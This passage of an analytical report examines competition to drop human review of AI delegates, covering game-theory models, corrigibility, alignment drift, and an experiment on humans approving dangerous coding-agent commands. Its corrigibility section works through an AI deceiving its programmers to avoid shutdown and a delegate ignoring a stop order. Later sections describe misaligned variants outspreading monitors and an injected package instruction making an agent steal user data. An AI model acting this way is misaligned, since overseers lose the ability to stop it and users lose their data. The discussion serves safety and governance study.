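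| | Your rival reviews | Your rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| You review | 3 − c − (1 − q)L | 3 − S − c − (1 − q)L |
| You don't review | 3 + S − L | 3 − L |

Dropping review changes your payoff by S + c − qL, whether or not your rival reviews. So your best choice doesn't depend on what your rival does, and you do better without review whenever the loss it prevents, qL, is smaller than S + c.

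When both principals drop review, neither is faster than the other and the speed advantage disappears. Each has saved c and given up qL. There are therefore three possible outcomes:

- If qL is below c, both drop review and both are better off.
- If qL is between c and S + c, both drop review and both are worse off.
- If qL is above S + c, both keep reviewing.

Take S = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.5, so that the dividing lines are at 1 and 3.

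| Expected loss L | Loss prevented qL | Both review | Only you drop review | Only your rival drops it | Neither reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | Both drop review and gain 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Both drop review and lose 1 |
| 8 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | Both keep reviewing |

At L = 4, each principal would rather have both review than neither, yet each does better by dropping review whatever the other does. A coordinated floor would leave both better off by 1. At L = 1, the same floor would leave each worse off by 0.5, and at L = 8 it would change nothing. Some of these payoffs are negative, but adding 10 to every payoff would not change the choice between reviewing and not reviewing. If the principals were really losing money, though, they might stop using delegates, which is not an option in the game.

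The band in which both lose is as wide as the speed advantage, S. Without S, a principal would drop review only when doing so was good for both. A delegate that makes fewer errors can also move a market into the band. As L falls from 8 to 4, two principals who had good reason to review stop doing so and end up worse off than if both had continued. If L then falls to 1, the lack of review no longer hurts them. A coordinated floor can therefore help the principals most when delegates are fairly reliable but still make mistakes that cause large losses, so its value doesn't fall steadily as delegates improve.

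The quality of review matters as much as the size of the loss. At L = 8, both principals keep reviewing only if their reviewers stop more than 37.5% of the harm. At L = 4, the reviewers would have to stop more than 75%, a demanding standard that can be compared with the catch rates measured in experiments. Below L = 3, even perfect reviewers wouldn't be enough to keep both principals reviewing. Reviewers may also get worse or more expensive over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is fragile because firms can multiply AI labour by adding computing power, while people learn to verify slowly, through experience, and get less of that experience once firms automate junior work. In the game, this would lower q or raise c, and either change makes review harder to sustain.

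The game's most important omission may be that principals can review some actions and not others. Suppose a filter sends the riskiest tenth of actions to a person, and reviewing them prevents 40% of the total harm, compared with 50% under full review. If the cost and delay both fall to a tenth, then at L = 4 selective review prevents a loss of 1.6 while S + c is only 0.3, so a principal would keep it even against an unreviewed rival. This result depends on how well the filter identifies dangerous actions, but the example shows how competition could remove most reviews but not the most valuable ones.

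Repetition can also help review survive. Suppose the two principals meet every month with L = 4, and each promises to review until the other stops, and then never to review again. A principal who breaks the promise gains 1 this month and loses 1 in every later month, so keeping it is worthwhile if the principal values next month's money at least half as much as this month's. However, each must see whether the other is really reviewing, and from outside, an approval step that employees click through looks much the same as a careful one.

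### When outsiders bear part of the loss

L counts only the harm that falls on the principal. Suppose an unreviewed delegate does 8 units of harm, half of it to customers, bystanders or other firms. The principal then acts as if the loss were 4. Both principals drop review, although they would have kept it if they had borne the full 8. Outsiders now suffer 4 units of harm from each delegate instead of 2.

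If seven eighths of the harm falls on outsiders, each principal acts as if L were 1. Both drop review and are better off, each earning 2 instead of 1.5, while outsiders lose 7 for each delegate instead of 3.5. The principals have no reason to want a coordinated floor and would probably lobby against one. The industry may support a rule that stops competitors from hurting themselves, but protecting outsiders may require pressure from elsewhere. Fines would work by moving some of the outsiders' loss back onto the principal.

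Sometimes the outsiders are a firm's own competitors. If one online shop's delegate cheats its customers, people may come to distrust all online shops. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses a similar problem with job losses. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers spend less, but the firm loses only its own share of that spending. With N identical firms, each bears 1/N of the loss it causes, so the gap between private and shared interests widens as competitors are added. The same arithmetic would apply to lost trust. Suppose one shop's errors cost the whole trade 8, however many shops there are. The shop bears 4 of this if it has one rival, but only 1 if it has seven. *The AI Layoff Trap* is about automation and does not directly address review, so this is only an analogy.

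### A prisoner's dilemma and a way out of it

The payoffs at L = 4 form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting but both would be better off if neither did. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that AI use in general has this structure. People can either verify AI output when the stakes require it or accept it with little scrutiny to get more done. Someone who verifies while everyone else accepts falls behind, but if everyone accepts, undetected errors spread.

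Hila describes three states a society might settle into. In "delegation lock-in", even careful people stop checking because the majority's speed puts them at a disadvantage. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority continues to check and prevents complete lock-in. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions change incentives through rules, audits and penalties. Hila also thinks that people who discuss their standards openly can hold one another to them, whereas merely watching others get ahead tends to spread careless use.

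An equation describes why lock-in might last after its benefits have shrunk:

U = P/C + rn

U is what a person gains from delegating, P the quality of the result, C the effort it takes and n the number of other people who delegate. The term rn is the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. Hila assumes that beyond some point P falls as n rises, because errors multiply and people lose the ability to judge results. With invented values of C = 2 and r = 0.02, U is 10/2 = 5 when quality is 10 and nobody else delegates. If 100 others delegate and quality drops to 7, U rises to 7/2 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.5, so delegating becomes more attractive even though the results are worse.

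Hila gives no measured payoffs and assumes the ordering that produces a prisoner's dilemma. In the game above, that ordering holds only when qL lies between c and S + c. Showing that a market is in this dilemma therefore takes evidence that review would prevent more loss than it costs, and that the advantage of speed exceeds the net saving from review. It isn't enough that everyone has stopped reviewing, because they would also stop if review cost more than it saved.

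### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which only one team can win and a disaster harms everyone. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its own s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less a team gains by cutting precautions.

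A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider n teams that know nobody's ability, including their own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and that victory is now riskier by ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

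s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en

With µ = 1 and complete enmity, each team chooses s = 0.5 when there are two teams and s = 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. In this model, making the teams less hostile or merging some of them can reduce the risk as much as making each team more careful.

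Knowing more about the teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, complete enmity and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk when neither team knows any abilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and ability matters little, the race can be safer when both teams know both abilities than when each knows only its own.

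Armstrong and colleagues' finding concerns information about ability, so it need not conflict with the repeated game, where principals need to see each other's conduct to keep a promise to review. Two firms could prove to each other that they review their delegates without revealing how good the delegates are.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

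The race happens once, and the teams settle immediately on their final choices. The model omits customers who might leave a careless team and small accidents from which teams might learn. All teams have the same level of enmity. These assumptions suit a contest for a decisive military or technological lead better than they suit wholesalers quoting prices every day. Experimenters have since had people and AI models play race games, which can test whether real players cut safety as the equations predict.

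### Trusting a delegate with everything

All these models measure a delegate's errors by the average loss they cause. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a principal should let a delegate decide at all if its knowledge and values may both differ from the principal's. They find that trusting a delegate with every possible decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but trusting it with one kind of decision may not.

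In the first case, the delegate shares the principal's values, and the principal should hand over every decision only if she "totally trusts" the delegate's expectations. This means that, for any quantity and any t, if she learned that the delegate expected the quantity to be at least t, she would expect that too.

Their smallest example has two possible states of the world, a and b, which the principal thinks equally likely. She must choose between two options. Option 1 pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and option 2 does the reverse. Either is worth 0 on average to her. The delegate has better information. In state a, it gives a probability of 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b. In state b, it gives 0.1 to a and 0.9 to b. It would therefore calculate:

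- In state a, option 1 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and option 2 is worth −0.6, so it chooses option 1.
- In state b, option 1 is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and option 2 is worth 0.8, so it chooses option 2.

The delegate picks the winning option in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal instead of 0. Its beliefs are also closer to the truth than hers in both states, so she should trust it with any other bet on a or b.

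Now suppose, in the same example, that the delegate's values differ from the principal's because it receives a private bonus of 1.5 whenever it chooses option 1. In state a, it still chooses option 1. In state b, option 1 is now worth −0.8 + 1.5 = 0.7 to the delegate, which is still less than the 0.8 from option 2. The bonus doesn't change the delegate's choice in either state, so the principal still gets 1.

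Now divide the stakes by ten but keep the bonus, and let the principal also choose a guaranteed payment of 0.05. In state b, option 1 is worth −0.08 + 1.5 = 1.42 to the delegate, so it chooses option 1 in both states. The principal gets 0 on average, when she could have had 0.05 by deciding for herself. She was right to trust this delegate with the large bets, but she shouldn't trust it with the small ones. A delegate she could trust with every decision would need almost no bias, because some choices will always be close enough for a small bias to change them.

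Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a principal would delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich set, she must agree with the delegate's preferences once she learns exactly what it believes and wants. With a narrower set, she can openly disagree with some of its choices and still be right to delegate. In one of their examples, a principal faces a bet on rain at an unknown price. Her delegate thinks rain is 60% likely on days when it will certainly rain, and 40% likely on days when it certainly won't. It is far too cautious. Even when rain is certain, it will refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar, which she would accept if she knew what it knew. She should still delegate, because at every price its decisions are at least as good on average as the ones she would make alone.

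Delegates can also reach opportunities that their principals can't. Herrmann and colleagues compare two people, Alice and Bob, with the same beliefs and values, who decide whether to open boxes containing gains or losses. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three plus two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns about 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9, so Alice would gain by letting Bob choose for her, even if he charged a modest fee. Speed also gives delegates access to more opportunities. A shopper who insists on approving each purchase misses the overnight price that an automatic buyer can accept. But greater access can also expose a delegate to worse problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations that a slower principal would never have entered.

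These results support giving a delegate full autonomy in some domains and not others. They don't show how much review to keep, because the principal either hands over a decision or makes it herself, with no approval step. She also has no rival. Competition might lead her to delegate a domain where she expects the delegate to make worse decisions than she would, because her own would come too late.

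### A delegate that nobody can recall

Full autonomy can bring a bargaining advantage unrelated to speed. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions. Suppose that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he can hold out for more. But the buyer may be represented by an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000. If the board can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

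An approval step can weaken such a position. If a delegate can ask its principal for permission to pay more, the seller has a reason to keep pushing until it does. The seller has no such reason if the delegate has fixed instructions and no way to reach its principal. In the two-by-two game, this would add to S, and principals might drop review even in slow negotiations where a two-minute wait would do no harm.

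The advantage depends on the other side knowing about the instructions. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that a contract the other side can't see does not work as a commitment under certain standard conditions, including that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. It also finds exceptions when those conditions don't hold. A principal who wants an AI delegate to bargain hard would therefore usually have to prove both what its instructions are and that nobody can change them. Showing the instructions can also backfire, because a shop that can read a customer's true limit of $75 may charge exactly $75. Revealing a limit helps the customer only if it is lower than what they would really pay.

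If both sides commit themselves this way, they may miss a deal that would have suited both. If the seller had committed to a minimum of $19,000 before learning the buyer's limit, there would have been no sale, even though the buyer valued the house at $4,000 more than the lowest price the seller would have taken. Schelling recognised this danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which could make complicated commitments credible and so help people cooperate. The same ability could also prevent anyone from intervening when the stakes are high, and could make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

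But human approval doesn't always weaken a negotiator. Schelling also describes American officials who can hold firm in talks with other governments because Congress has fixed their position by law and won't meet in time to change it. A delegate whose offers need approval from a strict and slow-moving board could benefit in the same way. The weakness comes from a principal who is easy to reach and willing to give in. A firm could therefore keep a reviewer who can reject a bad deal but can't raise the offer, and lose little bargaining strength.

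## Whether principals who stop reviewing are still in charge

Suppose the wholesaler who was losing orders dropped her approval step three years ago. Since then her delegate has quoted prices, granted discounts and chosen which customers to pursue, and nobody has checked a quote before it went out. The business has done well, and the delegate has been intent-aligned throughout. She still owns the company, but it is less clear that she runs it. She may have little idea what her delegate does all day, and nobody has found out what would happen if they disagreed.

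### Four tests of control

Being in charge involves several abilities, and a principal can lose one while keeping the others. Four tests cover most of them:

1. She can find out what the delegate did and why. A log of 1,000 decisions an hour is little use if nobody can read it, but truthful answers to her questions might be enough.
2. She can redirect it. If she decides to favour small customers over large ones, its quotes change.
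3. She can revoke the delegation at a cost she could bear.
4. Outcomes follow her reasons. If she wants loyal customers treated well even when that costs money, the delegate treats them well, including in situations that her instructions never mentioned.

None of the tests requires an approval step, and having one doesn't guarantee a pass. The first three tests concern what the principal could do if she chose, while the fourth concerns what actually happens. A principal with an excellent delegate may therefore pass the fourth test long after she has lost the power to correct the delegate. The wholesaler could pass all four tests in her first year but fail the third test in her fifth year, once the last employee who knew how to price an order has left.

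### Owners who rarely look

Owners have long governed without reviewing most decisions, which is one reason to think a principal who stops reviewing is still in charge. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Shareholders keep the formal right to decide a few matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. They see almost none of the company's other decisions in advance, but they can replace the people who make them.

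Aghion and Tirole's model also shows why a sensible principal would stop looking. Let B be the value to her of the best available project. With probability E she learns enough to choose it herself. Otherwise she accepts the proposal of her agent, who has found a project with probability e. The agent picks the project that suits the agent best, which on average gives the principal a share α of B. Before she counts the cost of informing herself, she can expect:

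value = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

If she never informs herself, E is zero and the value is eαB. Informing herself therefore adds E·B(1 − eα). With B = 100, e = 0.95 and α = 0.9, she gets 85.5 if she never informs herself and 92.75 if she does so half the time, so the effort is worthwhile if it reduces her payoff by less than 7.25. If the agent improves until e is 0.99 and its goals match hers completely, the same effort adds only 0.5. A principal whose agent is very capable and shares her goals therefore has almost no reason to understand her own business, and real authority passes to the agent even if she has no rivals.

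She may not mind, since she now gets 99 without doing anything. She can still reverse any decision, and would if she learned it was wrong. But the comparison with shareholders is weaker than it looks, because the auditors, judges and rival managers who keep a human manager honest are about as quick and knowledgeable as the manager. Economists have seldom modelled a principal who understands far less than her agent, so their results are a poor guide to a delegate that is more capable than everyone who might check it.

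A firm can also lose the people who would know how to check. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI system to Aghion and Tirole's model. The AI finds the principal's best project with probability E, while an employee has to make an effort to learn anything. When the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI fails, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to make that effort. In their worked example, the employee's chance of finding out which projects are good is then 1 − E, which falls from 50% to 10% as the AI's success rate rises from 50% to 90%.

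The principal can lose from this even if the employee shares her goals completely. She then gets E + (1 − E)² of the best possible result, which is 1 with no AI, 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 0.91 with one that succeeds 90% of the time. Letting the employee make the final decision keeps more knowledge in the firm. If the AI's choice is worth only half as much to the employee as the employee's own favourite, the employee's chance of learning when working with the 90% AI rises from 10% to 55%. Athey and colleagues chose these functions for convenience and didn't fit them to any company, but the functions show how a principal could fail the first and third tests even though her delegate never misbehaved.

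### Influence to use later

A second argument for the wholesaler concerns principals who face ruthless competitors. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) begins with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable one.

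The name comes from game theory and doesn't mean that anyone has to watch a rival and imitate it. An aligned delegate would search for plans as well as an unaligned one does, then give the proceeds to its principal. Christiano calls these proceeds flexible influence, meaning money, technology and other advantages that serve many purposes, so people can decide later what they want. On this view, the wholesaler gives up control over her delegate's methods but still decides what the profits are for, so she doesn't need to understand how it won its customers.

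Christiano thought the assumption was not strictly true but close enough to be a sensible default, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The first and most important is a failure to align AI. Others could hurt principals even if their own delegates are faithful. People can be manipulated, and they need clean air and food, so an AI that needs neither can make threats that they can't return. A reckless minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't copy that threat. People also spend money on things other than influence. If they held 99% of the wealth and invested a tenth of it, while an AI invested its whole 1%, the AI would account for 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total investment.

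A commenter objected to the strategy-stealing assumption by describing a duel in which a gunfighter plans to copy his opponent's strategy. The strategy is to shoot first, and the gunfighter has been fatally shot by the time he learns this. Others replied that the assumption requires only that a comparable strategy exist, not that anyone wait to see what a rival does. But a principal who must approve every step is in much the same position as the slower gunfighter. The assumption can therefore reassure only principals who have already let their delegates act alone, and it doesn't help them keep an approval step.

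### Wei Dai's dilemma

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, argued that a delegate can't both defer to its user and keep up with unaligned rivals. People plan badly compared with an ideal strategist, so a delegate that respects its user's short-term wishes, including the mistaken ones, will lose to a rival without such a user. If it sets those wishes aside, it may compete well, but the user no longer controls it.

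He gave the example of a person playing chess against a far stronger program. The player may know that the program is getting into better positions, but can only respond by letting another program choose every move. The player gives up little by doing this, because the goal in chess is fixed and simple. The wholesaler has more to lose, since part of running a business is deciding what to aim for as circumstances change.

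Christiano replied that he had in mind an order such as making money while keeping the user in control of the business and its profits. This would leave the delegate free to plan as well as any rival, whereas an order to start a car company would tie it to its user's poor judgement. He also meant preferences "on reflection", roughly what the user would want after thinking the matter through, rather than what she would say if asked now.

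Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that a delegate was safe and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano's earlier essays had described assistants that learn, for example, that their user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano said that he meant those modest designs for one stage of training, and that the delegate that people eventually used would learn from a much more capable system.

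Another participant, riceissa, tried to settle the matter by listing six ways in which a preference can be short or long. Christiano chose two of them, so his delegate would attend to the near future and judge its next action instead of pursuing an open-ended goal. Separately, he wanted more reflection behind the preference. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, worried that such a delegate would feed people sweets, which they enjoy and avoid only because of the later consequences. Christiano replied that people already take later consequences into account when they rank what might happen soon.

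This is a fair answer to half of the dilemma, because the user's own planning ability no longer limits the delegate's. However, the user now depends on the delegate's estimate of what she would think, and she may be able to check that estimate only against what she thinks now.

### An order to stop

Suppose the wholesaler panics after a bad month and orders her delegate to stop quoting. The delegate correctly predicts that after a night's sleep she would want it to continue. If it keeps quoting, the wholesaler passes the fourth test but fails the third. Wei Dai pointed out that a delegate that follows what its principal would want on reflection might resist a real attempt to switch it off, even when its prediction is wrong.

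Part of the trouble was that "corrigible" had two meanings. In the narrower one, which comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a system must accept correction whether or not it agrees. The paper requires at least four things of such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' power to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

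Christiano's own essay, also titled *Corrigibility* (2017), uses the word as broadly as possible. A corrigible system helps its users find and fix their mistakes in building it, stay informed about what it does, clarify what they want, and gain resources and keep effective control of them. This definition comes closer to meeting all four tests at once. But Christiano expects the system to turn itself off because its user wants it to, so whether it obeys depends on how it understands her preferences.

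The narrow kind is hard to build into a system that maximises a score. Suppose the system scores 10 if nobody presses its off-switch and 2 for shutting down properly if somebody does. With a 50% chance of a press, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If misleading its programmers lowers the task score to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. Raising the shutdown score to 20 would instead let the system gain by provoking someone into pressing the switch. If both outcomes are worth 10, it gains nothing by interfering. Soares and colleagues explored this kind of indifference, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements, which include passing the same obedience on to any system the first one creates. Researchers have since tried ranking deference strictly above the task.

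Even an intent-aligned delegate may still need this. It would take an order to stop as good evidence that its principal wants it to stop, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how that reasoning can fail. In the framework he studies, an AI system is unsure what people value and learns it from their behaviour, so it has a reason to obey a shutdown command if it can learn from the command something about which actions are valuable. If the programmers have misdescribed the range of things people might value, the system may not learn this from the command, and it then loses that reason to obey. Christiano's essay makes a similar point about a system that accepts correction only because this serves goals it shares with its overseer: a slight difference in their goals can make them adversaries.

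So intent alignment doesn't guarantee that a principal passes the third test. Christiano conceded to Wei Dai that a delegate could satisfy its user's preferences on reflection without being corrigible, if the user would prefer that. He added that people might still want to enforce the power to stop it in every case, to protect against errors. That seems right. Unlike an approval step, this power causes no delay until somebody uses it, so a principal who keeps it should lose little to a faster rival.

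Bargaining is an exception. Schelling's buyer did well because nobody could change his agent's instructions in time. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether corrigible delegates could make binding promises, since nobody can trust a delegate's promise more than they trust the person who can overrule it. The reply was that an AI enforcing a treaty couldn't answer to either party, but might answer to a court, which wouldn't need to act quickly. A principal could also bind herself through a separate mechanism, then use a delegate she can still stop to carry out her side of the bargain.

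### When small errors compound

All of this assumes that the delegate stays faithful. Critch's multiplication shows how far it might drift:

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44

This holds only if each step keeps 99.99% of the alignment left by the previous step and nothing restores what is lost. A long line of delegates might lose alignment this way if each one designed its successor and passed on its own slightly distorted idea of what the principal wants.

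Christiano's essay explains why the line of successors might behave differently. A delegate that knows its principal's preferences only roughly can still know that she wants it to understand them better. It would therefore try to build a successor that serves her actual preferences rather than its own flawed copy of them. Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, so a stumble does little harm. He allows that some small errors could still knock a system out of the ravine.

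Suppose Critch's calculation also included correction, so that after each loss of 0.01%, the delegate closed a share r of the gap to perfect alignment. In the long run, its alignment would settle at r / (1 − 0.9999(1 − r)).

| What happens at each step | After a million steps |
|---|---|
| Alignment falls by 0.01% and nothing restores it | Alignment of 3.7 × 10^−44 |
| It falls by 0.01%, then the delegate closes 0.01% of the gap | Alignment of about 0.5 |
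| It falls by 0.01%, then the delegate closes 1% of the gap | Alignment of about 0.99 |
| The delegate makes a separate decision with a 0.01% chance of error | About 100 wrong decisions |

Even weak correction prevents the collapse, though it has to be much stronger than the drift to keep the delegate close to what its principal wants. The last row describes errors that don't feed into later decisions. If a million quotes each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the wholesaler sends out about 100 bad quotes. The chance that none is wrong is again 3.7 × 10^−44. Critch's number therefore matters when a single error would be fatal, as in a nuclear war, but hardly matters to a firm that can refund a customer.

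The direction of the errors matters as well. If a million steps each move the delegate's goals by 0.0001 in a random direction, most of the movements cancel and the typical total is about 0.1. If they all go the same way, the total is 100. Competition can push errors in the same direction, because a firm that tries many versions of its delegate and keeps the ones that bring in the most business will tend to keep errors that win orders and discard those that lose them.

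In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out when this kind of selection favors misaligned AI. He assumes that variants of an AI system spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything but risks a penalty. The misaligned variant spreads if its expected penalty is smaller than the share the aligned variant gives away.

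Suppose the aligned variant leaves people 10% of what it has, and monitors catch the misaligned variant half the time and take 10% of what it has. The misaligned variant then keeps 95% on average, while the aligned variant keeps 90%. If the misaligned variant starts as one system in a thousand, it will outnumber the aligned variant after about 128 rounds of growth. If the penalty is 30% instead, the misaligned variant keeps only 85% on average and dies out. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, they get worse at catching misalignment as it spreads among them. Once a third of the population is misaligned, the 30% penalty no longer stops the spread.

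Nobody knows how strongly a delegate would correct itself. Max Harms, who argues that corrigibility should be an AI system's only goal, shares some of Christiano's optimism about self-correction but doubts that it will appear automatically in systems that learn to please their users. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Harms said that essentially no experiments had followed from his proposal. A principal who has stopped reviewing therefore shouldn't rely on self-correction alone. Audits, customer complaints and comparisons with a rival's delegate can catch some of the errors it misses without delaying a quote.

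### Reasons, responsibility and goodwill

The wholesaler might do quite well under the account of control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The paper takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and applies it more widely. It sets two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

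Neither condition requires anybody to approve an action. A delegate that gives loyal customers good terms because the wholesaler cares about loyalty tracks her reasons better than a bored employee would. Tracking is essentially the fourth test. Tracing is harder for her to satisfy, and it adds a requirement that the four tests leave out. If neither she nor anyone else at the firm or the delegate's developer can say how the delegate sets prices or when it is likely to fail, she lacks meaningful control even if she likes every quote. In Athey and colleagues' model, people lose this sort of understanding as the AI improves.

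The republican tradition in political philosophy is stricter. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere even if he never does. By this standard, a principal loses freedom if her delegate could ignore her and she could do nothing about it. Even if it always does what she wants, she depends on its goodwill. Intent alignment describes that goodwill, so assuming a delegate is intent-aligned doesn't answer the objection.

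A defender of delegation can reply that people depend on surgeons and pilots without being dominated. Republican theorists would agree, because a patient can turn to courts, licensing boards and competing hospitals, even without approving each incision. The wholesaler likewise needs some power that doesn't depend on the delegate's cooperation, such as the ability to have a bank freeze its payments or have staff take over the work.

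Mohseni uses numbers to show what happens when such power runs out, though he models the AI as a party with its own goals, not as a faithful delegate. Suppose the AI could produce 80% of its output without people. Their help is then worth at most 20% of its output, so an AI that cares nothing for them would give up at most 20% of its resources for that help. If people need 10% to live as well as they did before AI, a bargain is possible. Once the AI can produce 95% alone, it would offer at most 5%, and people would have to impose losses on it or rely on its care for them to get the 10% they need. Mohseni also finds that people who value being able to correct the AI end up better off than before only if it cares enough to accept correction, even if its other goals are modest.

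The owner of a single firm can test whether she could manage without her delegate by stopping for a short time. If the wholesaler's employees took over the quoting for one week a year, she would be slower than her rival for about 2% of the time. In the earlier game, a principal who reviewed all year against an unreviewed rival gave up 3 in payoff, before counting the losses that review prevented. At the same rate, she would give up about 0.06 in a week, provided that the customers she disappoints come back. She might therefore be able to run this test even if competition keeps her from approving every quote. The week would show whether her staff can still price an order and whether the delegate hands over the work when she tells it to.

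## Experiments on how well people review AI decisions

In the earlier game between two rivals, a principal kept reviewing only if the reviewers prevented enough harm to cover the cost of review and the business lost through delay. The examples assumed that reviewers stop half of the harm. Several experiments have measured what share of bad actions people stop, and some found far less than half.

### One dangerous command in a session

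The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Its Claude Code is a delegate that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It can ask the user to approve each command or run in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks every action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment and gives it as one reason for the change.

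A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each tester worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through the session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

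The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
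| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have stopped six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed. Six catches are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a person who reads the same text as the machine is a poor backup for it.

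With the earlier values of S = 2 and c = 1 and a catch rate of 13.6%, a principal competing with a rival would keep reviewing only if the expected loss L were above 22. If an automated check were already in place and human review stopped only another 0.6% of the harm, L would have to exceed 500. These figures assume that every dangerous command does equal harm.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A reviewer who handles 30 decisions an hour would pass 50 within two hours. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

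With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. How well the figure applies to real work is much less certain. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people protecting their own projects might read more carefully, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful too. The experiment tested one kind of prompt, so it provides little evidence of how well people review invoices or diagnoses. It also favoured auto mode in one respect, since auto mode targets destructive commands and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be destructive. An order that is wrong only because of something the user knows would be harder for auto mode to spot.

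Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The company also sells the product that performed best in the comparison. It acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still miss 11% of the dangerous ones. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In his example, a software package contains instructions for the agent to download some files before running a test, and the download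 tool steals the user's data.

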